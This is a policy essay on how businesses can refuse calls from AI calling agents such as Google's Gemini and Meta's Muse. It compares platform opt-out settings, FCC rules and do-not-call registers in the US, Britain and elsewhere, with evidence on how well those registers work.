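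These reasons are weak when the caller is an AI agent. Software that can negotiate a restaurant booking can understand "please don't ring me again" without an employee to interpret it. The new rule still applies to all callers, including AI agents. A platform that books appointments could announce at the start of each call that opt-out requests must go through its website. If the owner then told the agent never to call her mobile again, the platform would have no duty under this rule to treat her consent as withdrawn, even if the agent understood her.

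Sellers can't do this, because the order did not change the opt-out requirements for sales calls. An AI voice that calls a mobile to sell card terminals must still offer a way to refuse during the call. A conversational agent could probably comply by saying "tell me to stop at any time", since the rule allows a voice-activated mechanism. It would have to say so almost immediately after giving the company's name, and hang up once the owner told it to stop.

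### The 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls

To refuse AI calls in particular, a person first has to know that the caller is an AI. Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur, found out only because he asked. On 7 August 2024 the FCC proposed a rule to solve this problem.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register, defined an AI-generated call as one that uses any technology based on machine learning, including large language models, to process natural language and produce a voice or text for an outbound call. That definition would have included most of the software in this field. It would not have included a restaurant's use of AI to answer its own phone, because the TCPA covers only those who make calls.

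The FCC proposed two kinds of disclosure. A company asking for consent to artificial-voice calls would have to state clearly that these might include AI-generated calls, and where written consent is needed, the agreement would have to authorise AI-generated content specifically. The caller would also have to disclose, at the start of every call with an AI-generated voice, that it was using the technology. The FCC asked whether a special tone might do this better than words, and whether people should be able to opt out of a company's AI calls while still receiving its other robocalls. It also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to make calls.

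For a business, disclosure at the start of the call was probably the most valuable part of the proposal. An employee who knows in the first seconds that she is talking to software can decide whether to continue, and can refuse it without offending a customer. If the FCC had attached disclosure to the existing duty to identify the caller, it would also have helped a shop with a landline, which the consent wording would not have done.

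Companies that make automated calls had reasons to resist, and the FCC itself raised several of them. Large companies had collected customers' consent over many years in a form that complied with the rules of the time. If the new wording applied to those customers too, the companies would have to ask them all again or risk lawsuits over calls that had been lawful. Separate consent for AI calls might also confuse people, and a separate opt-out might force them to refuse twice. The FCC asked whether it should exempt existing consents. That would have met the first objection, but the new wording would then not have covered most of the people whom companies already call.

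A simpler objection to disclosure during the call is that a caller must already identify itself, and people may care more about who is calling than about how the voice works. That seems right for a fraud alert from one's own bank. It's less convincing for a call to a restaurant, where the employee would like to know whether the voice can answer a question about allergies or only has instructions to book a table for four.

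Comments on the FCC's proposal closed in October 2024. As of 20 July 2026, the FCC's rules still did not define AI-generated calls or require callers to disclose them, and the draft order of September 2026 would not have changed either point. Google already does voluntarily what the FCC proposed, at least in the calls Gemini makes for customers. A federal rule would matter more for homemade agents and for sellers who think that introducing the caller as an AI would reduce their sales.

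### Getting the refusal out of the conversation

A recorded message needs a key-press menu because it can't understand a spoken refusal. An AI agent can, and it can also understand requests that no menu offers. A restaurant might say that it doesn't want calls during dinner service, or that it takes bookings from software but won't answer questions about availability. A traditional do-not-call list can't store such requests because it only lists numbers.

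An AI agent can understand a refusal and the business may still get another call, because the next call may begin as a new session, for a different customer, with no memory of the first. The software therefore has to save the refusal outside the conversation, and every system that dials for the platform has to check that record before calling. An agent that says "I won't call again" without doing this is making a promise it can't keep. It may be worse than a recorded message with a working key-press menu, because the receptionist hangs up believing she has dealt with the problem.

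A shop can easily test whether a refusal applies to all of an app's users. It refuses one call and, a couple of weeks later, asks a friend to request a booking through the same app. If the app calls again, it probably applied the refusal only to the first customer's account.

The delay matters more when software calls on behalf of many people. Suppose a platform's users prompt five calls a day to a popular restaurant. Ten business days is about two weeks, so the restaurant could receive another seventy calls before the deadline, even on a line the rule protects. Companies that process requests by hand may need that long, but a platform can update a database in seconds. The FCC already requires banks to honour a refusal of an exempt fraud-alert call immediately, and it could reasonably require the same of AI callers.

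A record of telephone numbers may also miss some of a business's lines. A restaurant may have a landline, a booking line and the manager's mobile, and an agent that finds one of them on the list could try another. The FCC is now considering a similar question, because an association of electric utilities has asked it to confirm that a refusal covers only the number for which the person revoked consent, and not every number on the same account. That reading is sensible for a utility with fraud or outage messages to deliver, but it would mean that a restaurant had to refuse the same platform separately on each phone.

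A platform can also be too quick to honour a refusal. A temporary waiter could tell an agent never to call again after a bad evening, and the owner might lose every booking from that platform without knowing why. If the restaurant closes and a florist takes over the number, the refusal still applies to the florist. An agent could ask whether the person has authority to refuse for the business, but this would prolong a call the person is trying to end. The platform should instead stop calling at once and give the owner an easy way to reverse the decision.

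The business also needs to be able to prove that it refused. The platform may have a transcript of the call, while the business has only someone's memory of it. A note of the date, time, number and words used would help if the owner later had to show she had revoked consent.

### Whom a refusal binds

When an AI voice is selling something, the telemarketing rules are clear that a request to stop calling binds the company the call is made for, even if a contractor placed the call and recorded the request. If a householder refuses an AI pitch for solar panels, the solar company has to stop calling her, but the contractor that supplied the voice can call her the next day for a window company.

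The rules even discourage the contractor from doing more, because it needs her express permission to pass her refusal to anyone except the company it was calling for and that company's affiliates. In 1992 the FCC worried that unscrupulous telemarketers could misuse information about people who didn't want calls, and a list of them is still personal information. A business that publishes its number has much less need for this privacy. An AI agent could easily ask, "Shall I stop all our clients from calling you?", and most shops would probably say yes.

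The same principle works poorly for personal AI agents. The agent calls on behalf of a customer, so a refusal would bind only her. If 400 people each asked the same platform to call a restaurant once a year, the restaurant could refuse all of them and would still have taken 400 calls. A lawsuit would not help, even if the restaurant's line counted as residential. The TCPA allows a private claim over the do-not-call rules only after more than one call in twelve months "by or on behalf of the same entity", and each customer is a separate entity.

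If the refusal bound the platform instead, the restaurant would have to refuse only once. The platform is also the only party that can easily honour the refusal, since it sees every request to call that number and can decline before dialling. It could tell the customer that the restaurant doesn't accept automated calls and offer her the number. She would lose a convenience, but she could still ring the restaurant herself if she is able to use the phone.

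It makes sense to apply an unqualified "don't call again" to the whole platform and let the business narrow it if it wishes. The main objection is the one that defeated revoke-all. An owner annoyed by one customer's agent, or by a stock check on a busy Saturday, may not mean to turn away everyone else who uses the platform. But a mistake does less harm here. Someone who accidentally cuts off her bank's fraud alerts may lose her savings, whereas a restaurant that accidentally cuts off a booking agent loses some bookings and can change its mind when it notices.

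To refuse a particular customer, a business has to know who the call is for. Telemarketers who call homes must give their own name and the name of the company they are calling for. An AI agent could similarly give the platform's name and the customer's. A restaurant could then refuse a man who has missed three bookings and still accept the platform's other customers. But a customer might not want to give her name just to ask about a price, and the platform's name should be enough for such a call.

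A platform may also run several calling services. Under the existing rules on sales calls to homes, a refusal extends to a company's affiliates only if the person would reasonably expect it to, given how the caller identified itself and what it was selling. In their June letter, the bankers, debt collectors and consumer advocates proposed that a division should count as a separate caller if it obtains its own consent and presents itself as separate throughout. By that logic, Google could treat its checks on opening hours and Gemini's bookings as different callers if it introduced them differently. But an employee who refuses the first call and hears "Google" in both would reasonably think her refusal covered the second.

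The refusal could also bind the telephony vendor, which supplies the numbers and connects the calls for several platforms. This would cover small or homemade agents that rent a line and keep no records. But the same vendor might carry calls from the restaurant's fish supplier and alarm company, so a waiter who refused one booking agent could block both. The vendor also may not hear the conversation, and would then know about the refusal only if the platform reported it. A more proportionate rule would have the vendor require every platform it serves to keep a working refusal list, and cut off those that don't.

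If a shop owner sued over calls to her mobile, a platform might prefer the court to treat the customer as the caller, since a refusal would then bind only that customer. But the platform would be arguing that the customer could owe the owner damages for asking an app to book a haircut, and few companies would want to explain that to their users. For calls to a shop's ordinary landline, federal law lets the platform decide which customers a refusal applies to.

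## The opt-outs run by Google, Meta and other calling platforms

An employee who answers one of Google's automated calls can say "Please remove my business from your list". Google describes this as a way to stop its automated calls to the business, so the request seems to cover calls on behalf of any customer, including those who haven't asked for one yet. No federal rule requires Google to offer this opt-out for a shop's landline.

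Some people would rely only on opt-outs run by each calling platform. A platform already sees every call request before its software dials, so it could start right away. Google can add a setting at any time, while the FCC spent more than two years on its revoke-all rule before abandoning it.

A platform can also offer choices that would be awkward to write into law. For example, it can let a garage take bookings from customers' AI agents but block calls that check its opening hours.

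Unlike a do-not-call list, a calling platform can combine requests so that a business has fewer calls to refuse. Google says it limits the number of calls it makes for the same information. If a dozen people ask what a garage charges for the same tyre, one call could answer them all.

### How a business refuses Google's calls

The quickest way to opt out is to say so during the call. Google suggests two phrases, the one above and "Please stop calling my business". The employee who answers doesn't need an account or password. But Google gives the same two phrases for booking calls and information checks, and doesn't explain whether refusing one kind also stops the other. An owner who wants to keep receiving booking calls would do better to use the settings.

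Google's settings are in the Business Profile, the listing that appears on Google Search and Maps. The owner can find three switches under "Business Profile settings" and then "Advanced settings". "Bookings and inquiries from customers" controls the calls Google makes for its users. "Keep your profile up to date" controls the calls and texts that check details such as opening hours and stock. "Post to your profile on your behalf" controls whether Google may turn what an employee tells it into a public update on the listing. According to Google, the business gets an email after each such post and can then remove it.

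These switches are still rather coarse for a restaurant. A single switch covers both bookings and inquiries, so a restaurant can't accept bookings made by software while refusing calls that only ask how long the wait is. It also can't choose when the calls come. Google avoids calling late at night and early in the morning, when most restaurants are closed, but doesn't promise to avoid other times, such as eight in the evening. Google also limits repeat calls but doesn't give a figure. That limit applies to calls for "the same info", which doesn't seem to include calls for two customers who each want a table.

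A business with many branches has to opt each profile out separately, according to client guidance from Uberall, which sells software for managing listings.

To opt out of calls that map its phone menu (the recorded "press one for sales" kind), a business has to ring +1-650-206-5555 and leave a voicemail with its name and number. A fourth switch would be easier for everybody. The calls seem to support Google's "Faster menu options" feature on Pixel phones, which shows callers a company's menu before the recording reads it out. This saves callers time and may mean that fewer of them end up in the wrong queue.

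Even after opting out, a business may occasionally get a "manual call" from Google to confirm its information. This makes impostors harder to spot, because staff can't assume that anyone who claims to be calling from Google is a fraud. They have to judge by what the caller wants. According to Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, its operators never ask for payment information over the phone or guarantee a special spot in its products.

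Google also has a web form for reporting problems with its automated calls and texts. Its instructions to businesses give no response time for these reports and no deadline for acting on a refusal.

| Google's call or message | How a business can stop it |
|---|---|
| Booking or inquiry for a customer | Say so on the call, or turn off "Bookings and inquiries from customers" |
| Automated check of opening hours or stock | Say so on the call, or turn off "Keep your profile up to date" |
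| Text or WhatsApp message to check details | Reply STOP, or turn off "Keep your profile up to date" |
| Call to map a phone menu | Leave a voicemail on the separate line |
| Manual call to check details | None found |
| Call for Me, from a customer's Pixel phone | None found |

### Whether the switches cover Gemini and Call for Me

Google's instructions to businesses describe calls that begin when a customer uses Search or Maps. They should also cover Ask Maps, a Maps feature that has begun calling local businesses for customers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*). It is less clear whether they cover calls that start in the Gemini app.

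The switches seem to work for Gemini's Tasks. Faisal reports that a business can refuse these calls through its Business Profile or by asking the system to stop during the call. Google is unlikely to have built a separate list, since the calls use the same technology. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* explains that Duplex already worked behind the scenes in many Google products before it became part of Tasks. We found no published test in which someone turned off the switch and then asked Gemini to call the business.

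Gemini's calls are also more limited than Google's business pages suggest. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Gemini calls only verified US businesses, and before dialing it shows the user the number and the information it will share. If the restaurant asks for something outside the user's instructions, Gemini ends the call and reports back to the user.

Call for Me, a Pixel feature, places calls from the customer's own number. Blake (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, describes the rules in Google's support document. Gemini must introduce itself as an AI assistant, give the user's name and say that it is recording. It may not make telemarketing calls, and Google limits how many calls a user can place in a day. Blake mentions no way for a business to opt out, and Google's instructions to businesses don't cover Call for Me.

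Google could easily extend its opt-out to Call for Me. Gemini already shows the user the number it is about to ring, so it could check that number against the list of businesses that have refused. Without that check, an employee who has told Google to stop may still hear Gemini introduce itself again, although Google could fairly argue that Call for Me is closer to an ordinary phone call, because the customer has to approve each call, can listen in and can take over. The feature is also spreading, and Keverenge reports that it reached Pixel 10 phones in November. For now, it is safer for an owner to assume that turning off Google's calls leaves Call for Me on.

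### From one tick-box to three switches

Google has let businesses opt out of its automated calls almost from the start. In 2018 it asked small businesses whether they would accept calls from its Assistant, and told Search Engine Land that it would disclose that the caller was an automated system. That October a tick-box appeared in some owners' settings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google My Business Adds Setting For Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2018) reproduces its wording, which covered both customers' bookings and occasional calls to confirm the details of the listing. Today's separate switches are an improvement, because owners who wanted the bookings then had to accept the confirmation calls too.

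Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that, by February 2019, the box for accepting these calls seemed to be ticked by default for both new and existing businesses. Consultants who manage local listings complained that Google should have asked first. The site's writer wasn't much bothered and said he was looking forward to talking to machines.

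Nine days later the same site reported a more serious complaint. Carolyn Hajnasiewicz, one of these consultants, had unticked the box by hand for about 200 locations, then found them all opted in again. She complained of "all my work for nothing" on a forum for local search specialists. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019) relayed her account without testing it and confidently attributed the problem to a bug.

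That is probably right, though the story rests on one person's account and includes no explanation from Google. But a bug has the same effect on a restaurant as a deliberate reversal. Hajnasiewicz discovered the change because she checked the settings again, which a busy owner of a single restaurant probably wouldn't have done. Marqii, which sells listing software to restaurants, advises owners to refresh the page after changing the settings to confirm that the switches stay off. This shows whether the settings were saved but wouldn't reveal a change made a week later.

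We found no later report of a reversal on this scale, and Google has voluntarily kept offering the opt-out for eight years, under several product names. Search Engine Journal's *Google Launches AI Phone Assistant To Call Businesses For You* reports that Google offered it in its test of Ask for Me, which rang garages and nail salons for prices and appointments. This record counts in favour of leaving opt-outs to the platforms. Still, an owner who last unticked the box in 2019 should check the current settings, because the old refusal may not cover Gemini.

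### When an AI receptionist takes the call

Some restaurants now use AI to answer their phones, so Google's automated calls may reach other software. Slang, which supplies one such AI "concierge", warns customers in its help page *Google Business Profile*, updated in May 2026, that the concierge may not give the reply Google's system expects when Google calls to check a restaurant's details. Google may then post inaccurate information on the listing or put it under review.

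Suppose Google's software calls to ask whether a restaurant is open on Christmas Eve. The concierge, which has only the regular hours, replies that it opens at five. Google updates the listing, and a family arrives to find the restaurant closed. No employee was on the call to notice the mistake.

A live supervisor monitors Google's information checks, and Google marks the resulting changes as "Pending" until it has reviewed them. This should catch obvious errors, such as a pizzeria listed as opening at 3 a.m., but would probably miss plausible ones, such as a closing time that is wrong by an hour. If Google also publishes a post based on the call, it emails the owner, who may then spot the error.

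Slang doesn't say how often this happens or describe a particular case, but it presumably thinks the problem is real, since the warning is unflattering to its own product. It tells all its customers to turn off the information checks and the automatic posts, but not the calls made for diners. That makes sense because an AI receptionist is there to take bookings. With the single tick-box of 2018, a restaurant that wanted to protect its listing would have had to give up those bookings too.

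When a customer's agent reaches an AI receptionist, the usual complaint, wasted staff time, mostly disappears. A restaurant might not care if forty agents rang during dinner, as long as diners could still get through and its phone supplier didn't charge by the minute. The bookings could still fail because each system has limits that the other can't change. GeekRadar explains that Gemini can't give a card number or pay a deposit over the phone. If the receptionist requires one of these to hold a table, the call ends and the customer has to sort it out herself.

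A restaurant could also instruct an AI receptionist to tell every automated caller to remove the restaurant's number from its list. This would take no staff time and would reach platforms the owner has never heard of, but it would work only with platforms that record spoken refusals. If the receptionist mistook Google for a sales caller and told it to stop, the restaurant might lose its Gemini bookings, and the owner would have little reason to check her Google settings for the cause.

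### What the other platforms offer

Google's system is much easier to examine than its rivals'. The table below relies on press coverage for Meta, xAI and Instinct, and on one setup guide for Bland, a company that lets AI agents place calls through its service. "Not checked" means that the company's own terms may include more information.

| Service | Disclosure to the business | Number shown | Opt-out for businesses | Complaints |
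|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's automated calls | Google, an automated system, recording | Designated Google numbers | On the call or in the Business Profile | Web form |
| Google's Call for Me | AI assistant, user's name, recording | The user's own | None found | None found |
| Meta's Muse | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI's Grok Bot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
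| Instinct's Concierge | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Bland, used with Muse | None found in its guide | A shared Bland number or a rented US number | None found in its guide | None found in its guide |

OpenAI isn't in the table because Keverenge, who compares the main calling assistants, doesn't list one from OpenAI. Keverenge describes what Muse, Grok Bot and Concierge can do for their users but doesn't mention any way for a business to refuse them. These companies may still have opt-outs, but the omission suggests that a restaurant owner who reads the technology news would not learn of them.

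Meta lets each user make up to 20 Muse calls a day, according to Kowalski, who cites its help page. This would stop one person from using Muse to call every garage in the state, but it does little for a popular restaurant that gets calls from many users, each well within the limit. A limit on the number of calls each business receives would help, but of the companies covered here, we found something similar only at Google.

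Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta has tested Muse calls in which a person in a call centre did the talking. An opt-out that covered only synthetic voices would miss these calls.

xAI lets Grok Bot call an individual only with consent, but doesn't seem to require the same from businesses. So asking for permission in advance is practical for an AI calling service, at least when the service has few people to ask.

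A business that refuses calls from one company may still hear from the same agent through another. Bland publishes instructions for connecting its service to Muse, so a Muse user can place calls through Bland's phone lines. If a restaurant persuaded Meta to stop calling, there is no obvious reason why that refusal would reach Bland. A user can start with $2 of free credit, and the restaurant then sees a number shared by Bland's customers. For $19.99 a month, after a cheaper first month, the user gets her own US number. She can make one call at a time, for up to an hour each.

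The user may not be paying close attention to these calls either. According to Bland, Muse follows its user's approval settings, and a permission can carry over to future actions, so someone who approved one call might not have to approve the next. When an employee complains to such an agent, the customer it is calling for may not know about the call.

### Who should have to act first

The strongest argument for including businesses by default is that most owners never look at their settings. If Google called only businesses that had asked for its calls, it would reach very few of them, and few of the half-empty restaurants that would welcome a booking. Google's calls to check business information also benefit other people. According to Google, by 2020 it had made more than 3 million updates to listings for pharmacies, restaurants and grocery stores since the start of the pandemic, and people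 had seen these updates more than 20 billion times. These figures don't show how many of the updates were correct, but accurate hours save people wasted trips.

The same inertia weakens any claim that businesses have agreed to the calls. If hardly anyone looks at the settings, Google can infer almost nothing about what an owner wants from a switch that is still on. Enrolling businesses by default also leaves the work of opting out to the side with less time. Google can write its calling software once, but Hajnasiewicz had to untick 200 boxes, apparently without effect.

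I think whether an AI may call a business without permission should depend on who benefits. A restaurant that publishes its number is asking for bookings, so it seems reasonable to let a customer's agent try once, if the agent says what it is and stops when asked. Calling to check the restaurant's hours without permission is harder to justify, though the restaurant gains from a correct listing. Calls to map phone menus should be off by default, because most of the benefit goes to Pixel owners and Google. A short question at the end of the first call, such as "May we call again?", would let businesses decide about all three kinds of call without visiting a settings page.

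Most businesses that Gemini calls should be able to use the opt-out settings, because it calls only verified businesses and, as Slang notes, a business must verify its profile to use them. Some owners have never verified theirs, or have left the login with a marketing agency they no longer use, but they can still refuse during a call. Unverified businesses have more reason to complain about calls other than Gemini's, because they can't refuse until they receive one.

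I worry more about whether Google honors the opt-outs. Google decides what counts as a refusal, keeps the only record of it and handles the complaints. It has good reason to respect refusals, since many of these businesses also buy its advertising, but it also wants Gemini to succeed when a user asks for a table. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken promise to stop calling as a deceptive practice, but it would first need someone to notice, as Hajnasiewicz did. Google could make violations easier to notice by showing each business the date of its refusal and a log of every call since. An outside auditor could test the system by opting out a sample of numbers and having volunteers ask Gemini to call them.

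None of this would help with the other companies. Calling businesses by default is tolerable when one well-known platform does it and the owner can stop the calls with a single sentence. If twenty platforms do the same, each can call without asking first under its own rules, and the owner has to refuse twenty times. She might manage to opt out of Google's calls, since she already has a profile there. She is much less likely to have an account with Instinct, or to know that Bland exists until an agent using one of its numbers interrupts her lunch service.

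## A do-not-call register for business numbers

With a do-not-call register, the owner could refuse all twenty platforms at once, as well as any that launch later. The register would also stop the first call, which a spoken refusal can't do. And she would have a dated record of her refusal that no calling platform controls.

Without a register, a business that wants no calls from any calling service has to refuse each one separately, whereas a register would let it refuse them all with one registration. If 20 services operated in a country and 100,000 businesses wanted none of their calls, those businesses would need to make 2 million separate refusals or 100,000 registrations. A twenty-first service would require another 100,000 refusals but no new registrations.

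The callers have more to do, because each service must check every number it dials, even though most won't be on the list. If each of the 20 services makes 50,000 calls a day, together they need a million checks a day. Each check takes a fraction of a second, which is trivial compared with the three minutes the software may then spend on hold.

The advantage shrinks if only a few of the k services call a given business. A bakery that gets AI calls only from Google can say "Please stop calling my business" and may never need a register.

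### How the US Registry works

The National Do Not Call Registry doesn't protect business lines, but telemarketers have had to check it since 2003, so its procedures are a useful model for a business register. A person can register a number for free online or by calling a toll-free line from that number. According to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), telemarketers must remove newly registered numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. Someone who registers today may therefore get lawful sales calls for another month.

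Registrations don't expire. They were originally meant to lapse after five years, but Congress abolished that rule in 2008, before any had lapsed. The FTC's *Do-Not-Call Registry Fee Extension Act of 2007 Biennial Report to Congress*, which covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, explains how the agency removes old entries instead. Each month its contractor looks for numbers that have passed to a new customer, and deletes a number only if both the name and the address on the account have changed. This protects people who switch phone companies. It would work less well for shops, since a new tenant who kept the old number would inherit the registration.

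Callers pay for the system. They must subscribe every year, and the first five area codes are free, according to TCPAWorld's *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, each further area code has cost $85, up to $23,425 for the whole country, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call fees*. In fiscal year 2025, most subscribers (7,182) stayed within the free allowance, 709 claimed an exemption, and 1,834 paid a total of $17.7 million.

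The Registry held 258.5 million numbers at the end of September 2025, up from 244.3 million four years earlier. Over the same period, the number of organisations using it fell from 12,107 to 9,725. These figures don't show whether fewer companies are telemarketing or more are calling without checking the Registry.

Charities, political campaigns and survey companies don't have to consult the list. A seller may also call a registered customer for 18 months after a purchase, or three months after an inquiry, unless the customer has told it to stop. The FTC acknowledges that many people mistake these calls for violations because they don't know about this exception. On a business register, the same exception would exempt many more callers. A garage buys from dozens of suppliers, and each could call it for 18 months after a purchase.

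A company can also call a registered person who has agreed to it in writing, and some marketers manufacture that agreement. The FTC describes "consent farms", websites that offer free prizes or job leads and then treat visitors as having consented to calls from dozens or even hundreds of companies. The agency says this isn't valid consent and has sued over the practice.

In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation, but the FTC has collected well under a dollar per alleged call. Since 2003 it has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over what it alleges were billions of unwanted calls, and has collected nearly $400 million.

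### Britain's register for companies

Companies in Britain have been able to register their numbers since 2004. The *Explanatory Note* to that year's amending regulations says they opened the existing register to "corporate subscribers". Companies use the part called the Corporate Telephone Preference Service (CTPS). Sole traders and some partnerships use the household list, the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), so a self-employed plumber can register her mobile there whether or not it counts as a business line. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, tells companies that sell to businesses to check both lists before making live calls.

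*The Privacy and Electronic Communications (EC Directive) Regulations 2003* prohibit unsolicited marketing calls to a number that has been on the register for at least 28 days. They also prohibit such calls to anyone who has told the caller to stop, registered or not. A registered business can still give a caller permission, and can withdraw it at any time. For example, a garage can register and still let its parts supplier ring with offers. This answers much of the FCC's old complaint that a central list is all-or-nothing.

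A company has to register in writing, and the same regulations entitle it to a written reminder each year that its number is listed. Callers pay to access the register, and the fees must roughly match the cost of running it.

It is harder to establish how well the CTPS works. Galexia's *Emerging Best Practice in Do Not Call Registers* (2009), a review of several countries' systems, counts the household list as a success but calls the corporate list's effectiveness "less clear". By 2013 some marketers wanted to scrap the CTPS. According to *Could getting rid of CTPS be a wasted effort?* (2013), by the trade association DMA, few businesses knew about the list, regulators had little appetite for prosecution, and the registration system was flawed. The register held 2.6 million numbers in 2013, and Data8's *Corporate Telephone Preference Services (CTPS)* lists over 1.2 million for April 2025.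 Data8 is a vendor and may count differently, but if the two figures are comparable, the register has lost about half its numbers.

The ICO now enforces the register. In May 2026 it fined Energy Prices Direct, a Glasgow company, £160,000 for making more than 700,000 sales calls to numbers on the two lists, according to the ICO's *Glasgow-based energy company fined £160,000 for making unsolicited marketing calls* (2026). That is about 23 pence a call. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

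### Whether the British rules cover an AI that converses

Britain has a separate, stricter rule for automated sales calls, which applies whether or not the number is registered. The caller needs prior consent that specifically covers automated calls from that caller, and the ICO applies this to calls to companies as well as to individuals. If the rule covers AI voices, a British café's landline therefore has protection that an American café's lacks.

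Regulation 19 covers an AI call only if the call is a marketing communication "comprising recorded matter" and the caller uses a system that can dial a series of numbers automatically and transmit sounds "which are not live speech". The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2025) against Home Improvement Marketing quotes the regulation in full.

Home Improvement Marketing commissioned 2.4 million calls from an overseas call centre that used "avatar" software, which played recorded clips and chose the next clip according to the answer it received. The ICO fined the company £300,000 under regulation 19, so a caller can't escape the rule just by making its recordings interactive. But avatar software can only play pre-recorded options, as the ICO explained in *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), whereas an AI caller composes its sentences during the call.

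*Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for?*, a legal commentary from smb.london, suggests that this difference may put generative voice tools outside the rule. Even if the software assembles its speech from recorded sounds, nobody recorded the messages. The argument is reasonable for "recorded matter" but weaker for "live speech", which most people would take to mean somebody speaking. The EU directive that these regulations implemented refers to automated calling systems "without human intervention", which describes an AI caller well, and a British court might take that into account.

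The ICO's guidance leaves the same gap, because an AI caller fits neither of its definitions. *What are live direct marketing calls?* defines a live call as one in which a live person is speaking, and an automated call as one that plays a recorded message.

Registration is useful because the ban on calling registered numbers covers "unsolicited calls for direct marketing purposes", with no mention of live speech or recordings. If a court held that generated speech falls outside regulation 19, a company selling card terminals by AI could ring unregistered cafés without consent, but not registered ones. A café that wants to be sure of protection should therefore register, even though regulation 19 may already protect it.

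None of this would have helped Dave Strauss with the booking bot, because both rules cover only marketing, and a diner's agent asking for a table isn't advertising anything. The ICO says a call to check that someone's details are correct isn't marketing either, and Google's calls about opening hours look much the same.

### Canada, Australia and Germany

Britain is unusual in keeping a list for companies. Canada exempts sales calls to businesses from its National Do Not Call List, although each telemarketer must keep its own list and honour a business's request to stop. Australia's register accepts numbers used mainly for private or domestic purposes, fax numbers, and numbers used by government bodies and emergency services. In 2009 the government proposed opening it to all business numbers, but the law Parliament passed the next year was narrower.

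Germany has no register and relies on consent. Under section 7 of its Act Against Unfair Competition, a seller needs a consumer's express consent before phoning. A seller phoning a business needs at least presumed consent, meaning specific grounds for believing that this business would want the call. For example, a seller of card terminals probably can't phone a café just because cafés generally take cards. A seller using an "automatic calling machine" needs express consent from whoever it calls, whether a business or a consumer.

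A German café thus has no list to join or keep current. The disadvantage is that presumed consent is a matter of judgement, so an honest seller and a café owner can disagree about whether a call was lawful, whereas with a register they could look it up.

### Whether registers reduce calls

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of Britain's household list, described in Ipsos MORI's *Telephone preference service* (2014). Participants recorded every unwanted call they received during four weeks in November 2013. The researchers then registered half of them, chosen at random, and everyone kept a second diary in March 2014. All had agreed that they might be registered, but nobody knew who had been until the trial ended, according to WiredGov's *Measuring the effectiveness of the Telephone Preference Service* (2014). The table gives the average number of calls per person in each four-week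 period:

| Type of call | Registered group, before | Registered group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live sales calls | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| All nuisance calls | 11.9 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Calls fell in both groups. After adjustment for the fall in the control group, registration reduced live sales calls by 31% and all nuisance calls by 35%. In the second period, 45% of the registered group had no live sales calls, compared with 26% of the control group. Registered people who had recorded 11 or more calls in the first diary still averaged about eight in the second.

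The trial was carefully designed, though 310 of the 1,092 people who returned the first diary didn't return the second. Its larger problem is that it measured households, and did so more than a decade ago. A similar trial with business lines would be the obvious way to settle the argument about the CTPS, but nobody seems to have run one.

The American figures show a much larger effect but are less reliable. The FTC promoted an early survey in which registered people reported 6 telemarketing calls a month and unregistered people 22. Registered people also said their calls had fallen by 80%. In *Telemarketing* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned the 80% figure because it depended on people's memories and the sample may not have been representative. People who had just signed up may also have overstated the fall because they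 expected the register to work.

The economists Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png studied how the US list affected people who weren't on it. They used the Registry's timetable, as HKUST (2017) explains. Registrations made by the end of August 2003, the first wave, all took effect on 1 October, and later ones took three months to process. A 1% increase in a market's first-wave registrations was associated with a 3.1% increase in its later registrations.

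*Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?* (Hui, 2014) offers an explanation. The list separates people who don't want sales calls from people who might, so telemarketers concentrate on people who haven't registered, and those people then register too. The study counted registrations, not calls, so it is indirect evidence that some of the calls a register prevents go to somebody else.

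A register might shift fewer calls onto unregistered businesses when the callers are AI. A call centre with fifty employees has limited hours, so when it can't ring one business, it has time to ring another. Software that can already ring every garage in the county doesn't have to choose between them, so losing one number needn't mean more calls to the rest. Some businesses may also welcome the calls that do shift. If a packed restaurant registers, a customer's AI agent will probably try the half-empty one down the road.

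### What complaint figures can't show

Complaint counts are the most often quoted figures because the FTC publishes them every year. It received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in late 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in fiscal year 2017. The monthly average fell to about 92,000 in 2024, then rose to about 133,000 in 2025. Complaints of all kinds totaled about 5 million in 2021, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025.

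The Registry kept growing throughout, so its size can't explain both the rise and the fall. The FTC attributes part of the decline since 2017 to its enforcement. That may be right, but phone companies were also blocking more calls, and people may have given up complaining. In announcing the 2025 figures, the FTC said that "unwanted calls" were about 48% lower than in 2021, but that figure is the drop in complaints, not calls. The FTC warns in its data book that the complaints are unverified and don't come from a survey.

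Very few unwanted calls lead to a complaint. Energy Prices Direct made 700,000 calls and drew just over 30 complaints, or about one for every 20,000 calls. Home Improvement Marketing made 2.4 million calls and drew 274 complaints. At rates that low, one television report could double the number of complaints even if the number of calls stayed the same.

The US figures are even less informative about businesses. The FTC accepts a complaint about a live caller only after checking that the number is on the Registry, so an ordinary sales call to a shop shouldn't appear in them. The published totals also have no separate category for AI, and a person who mistakes a generated voice for a human one will presumably report a live caller.

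### The register for 911 call centres

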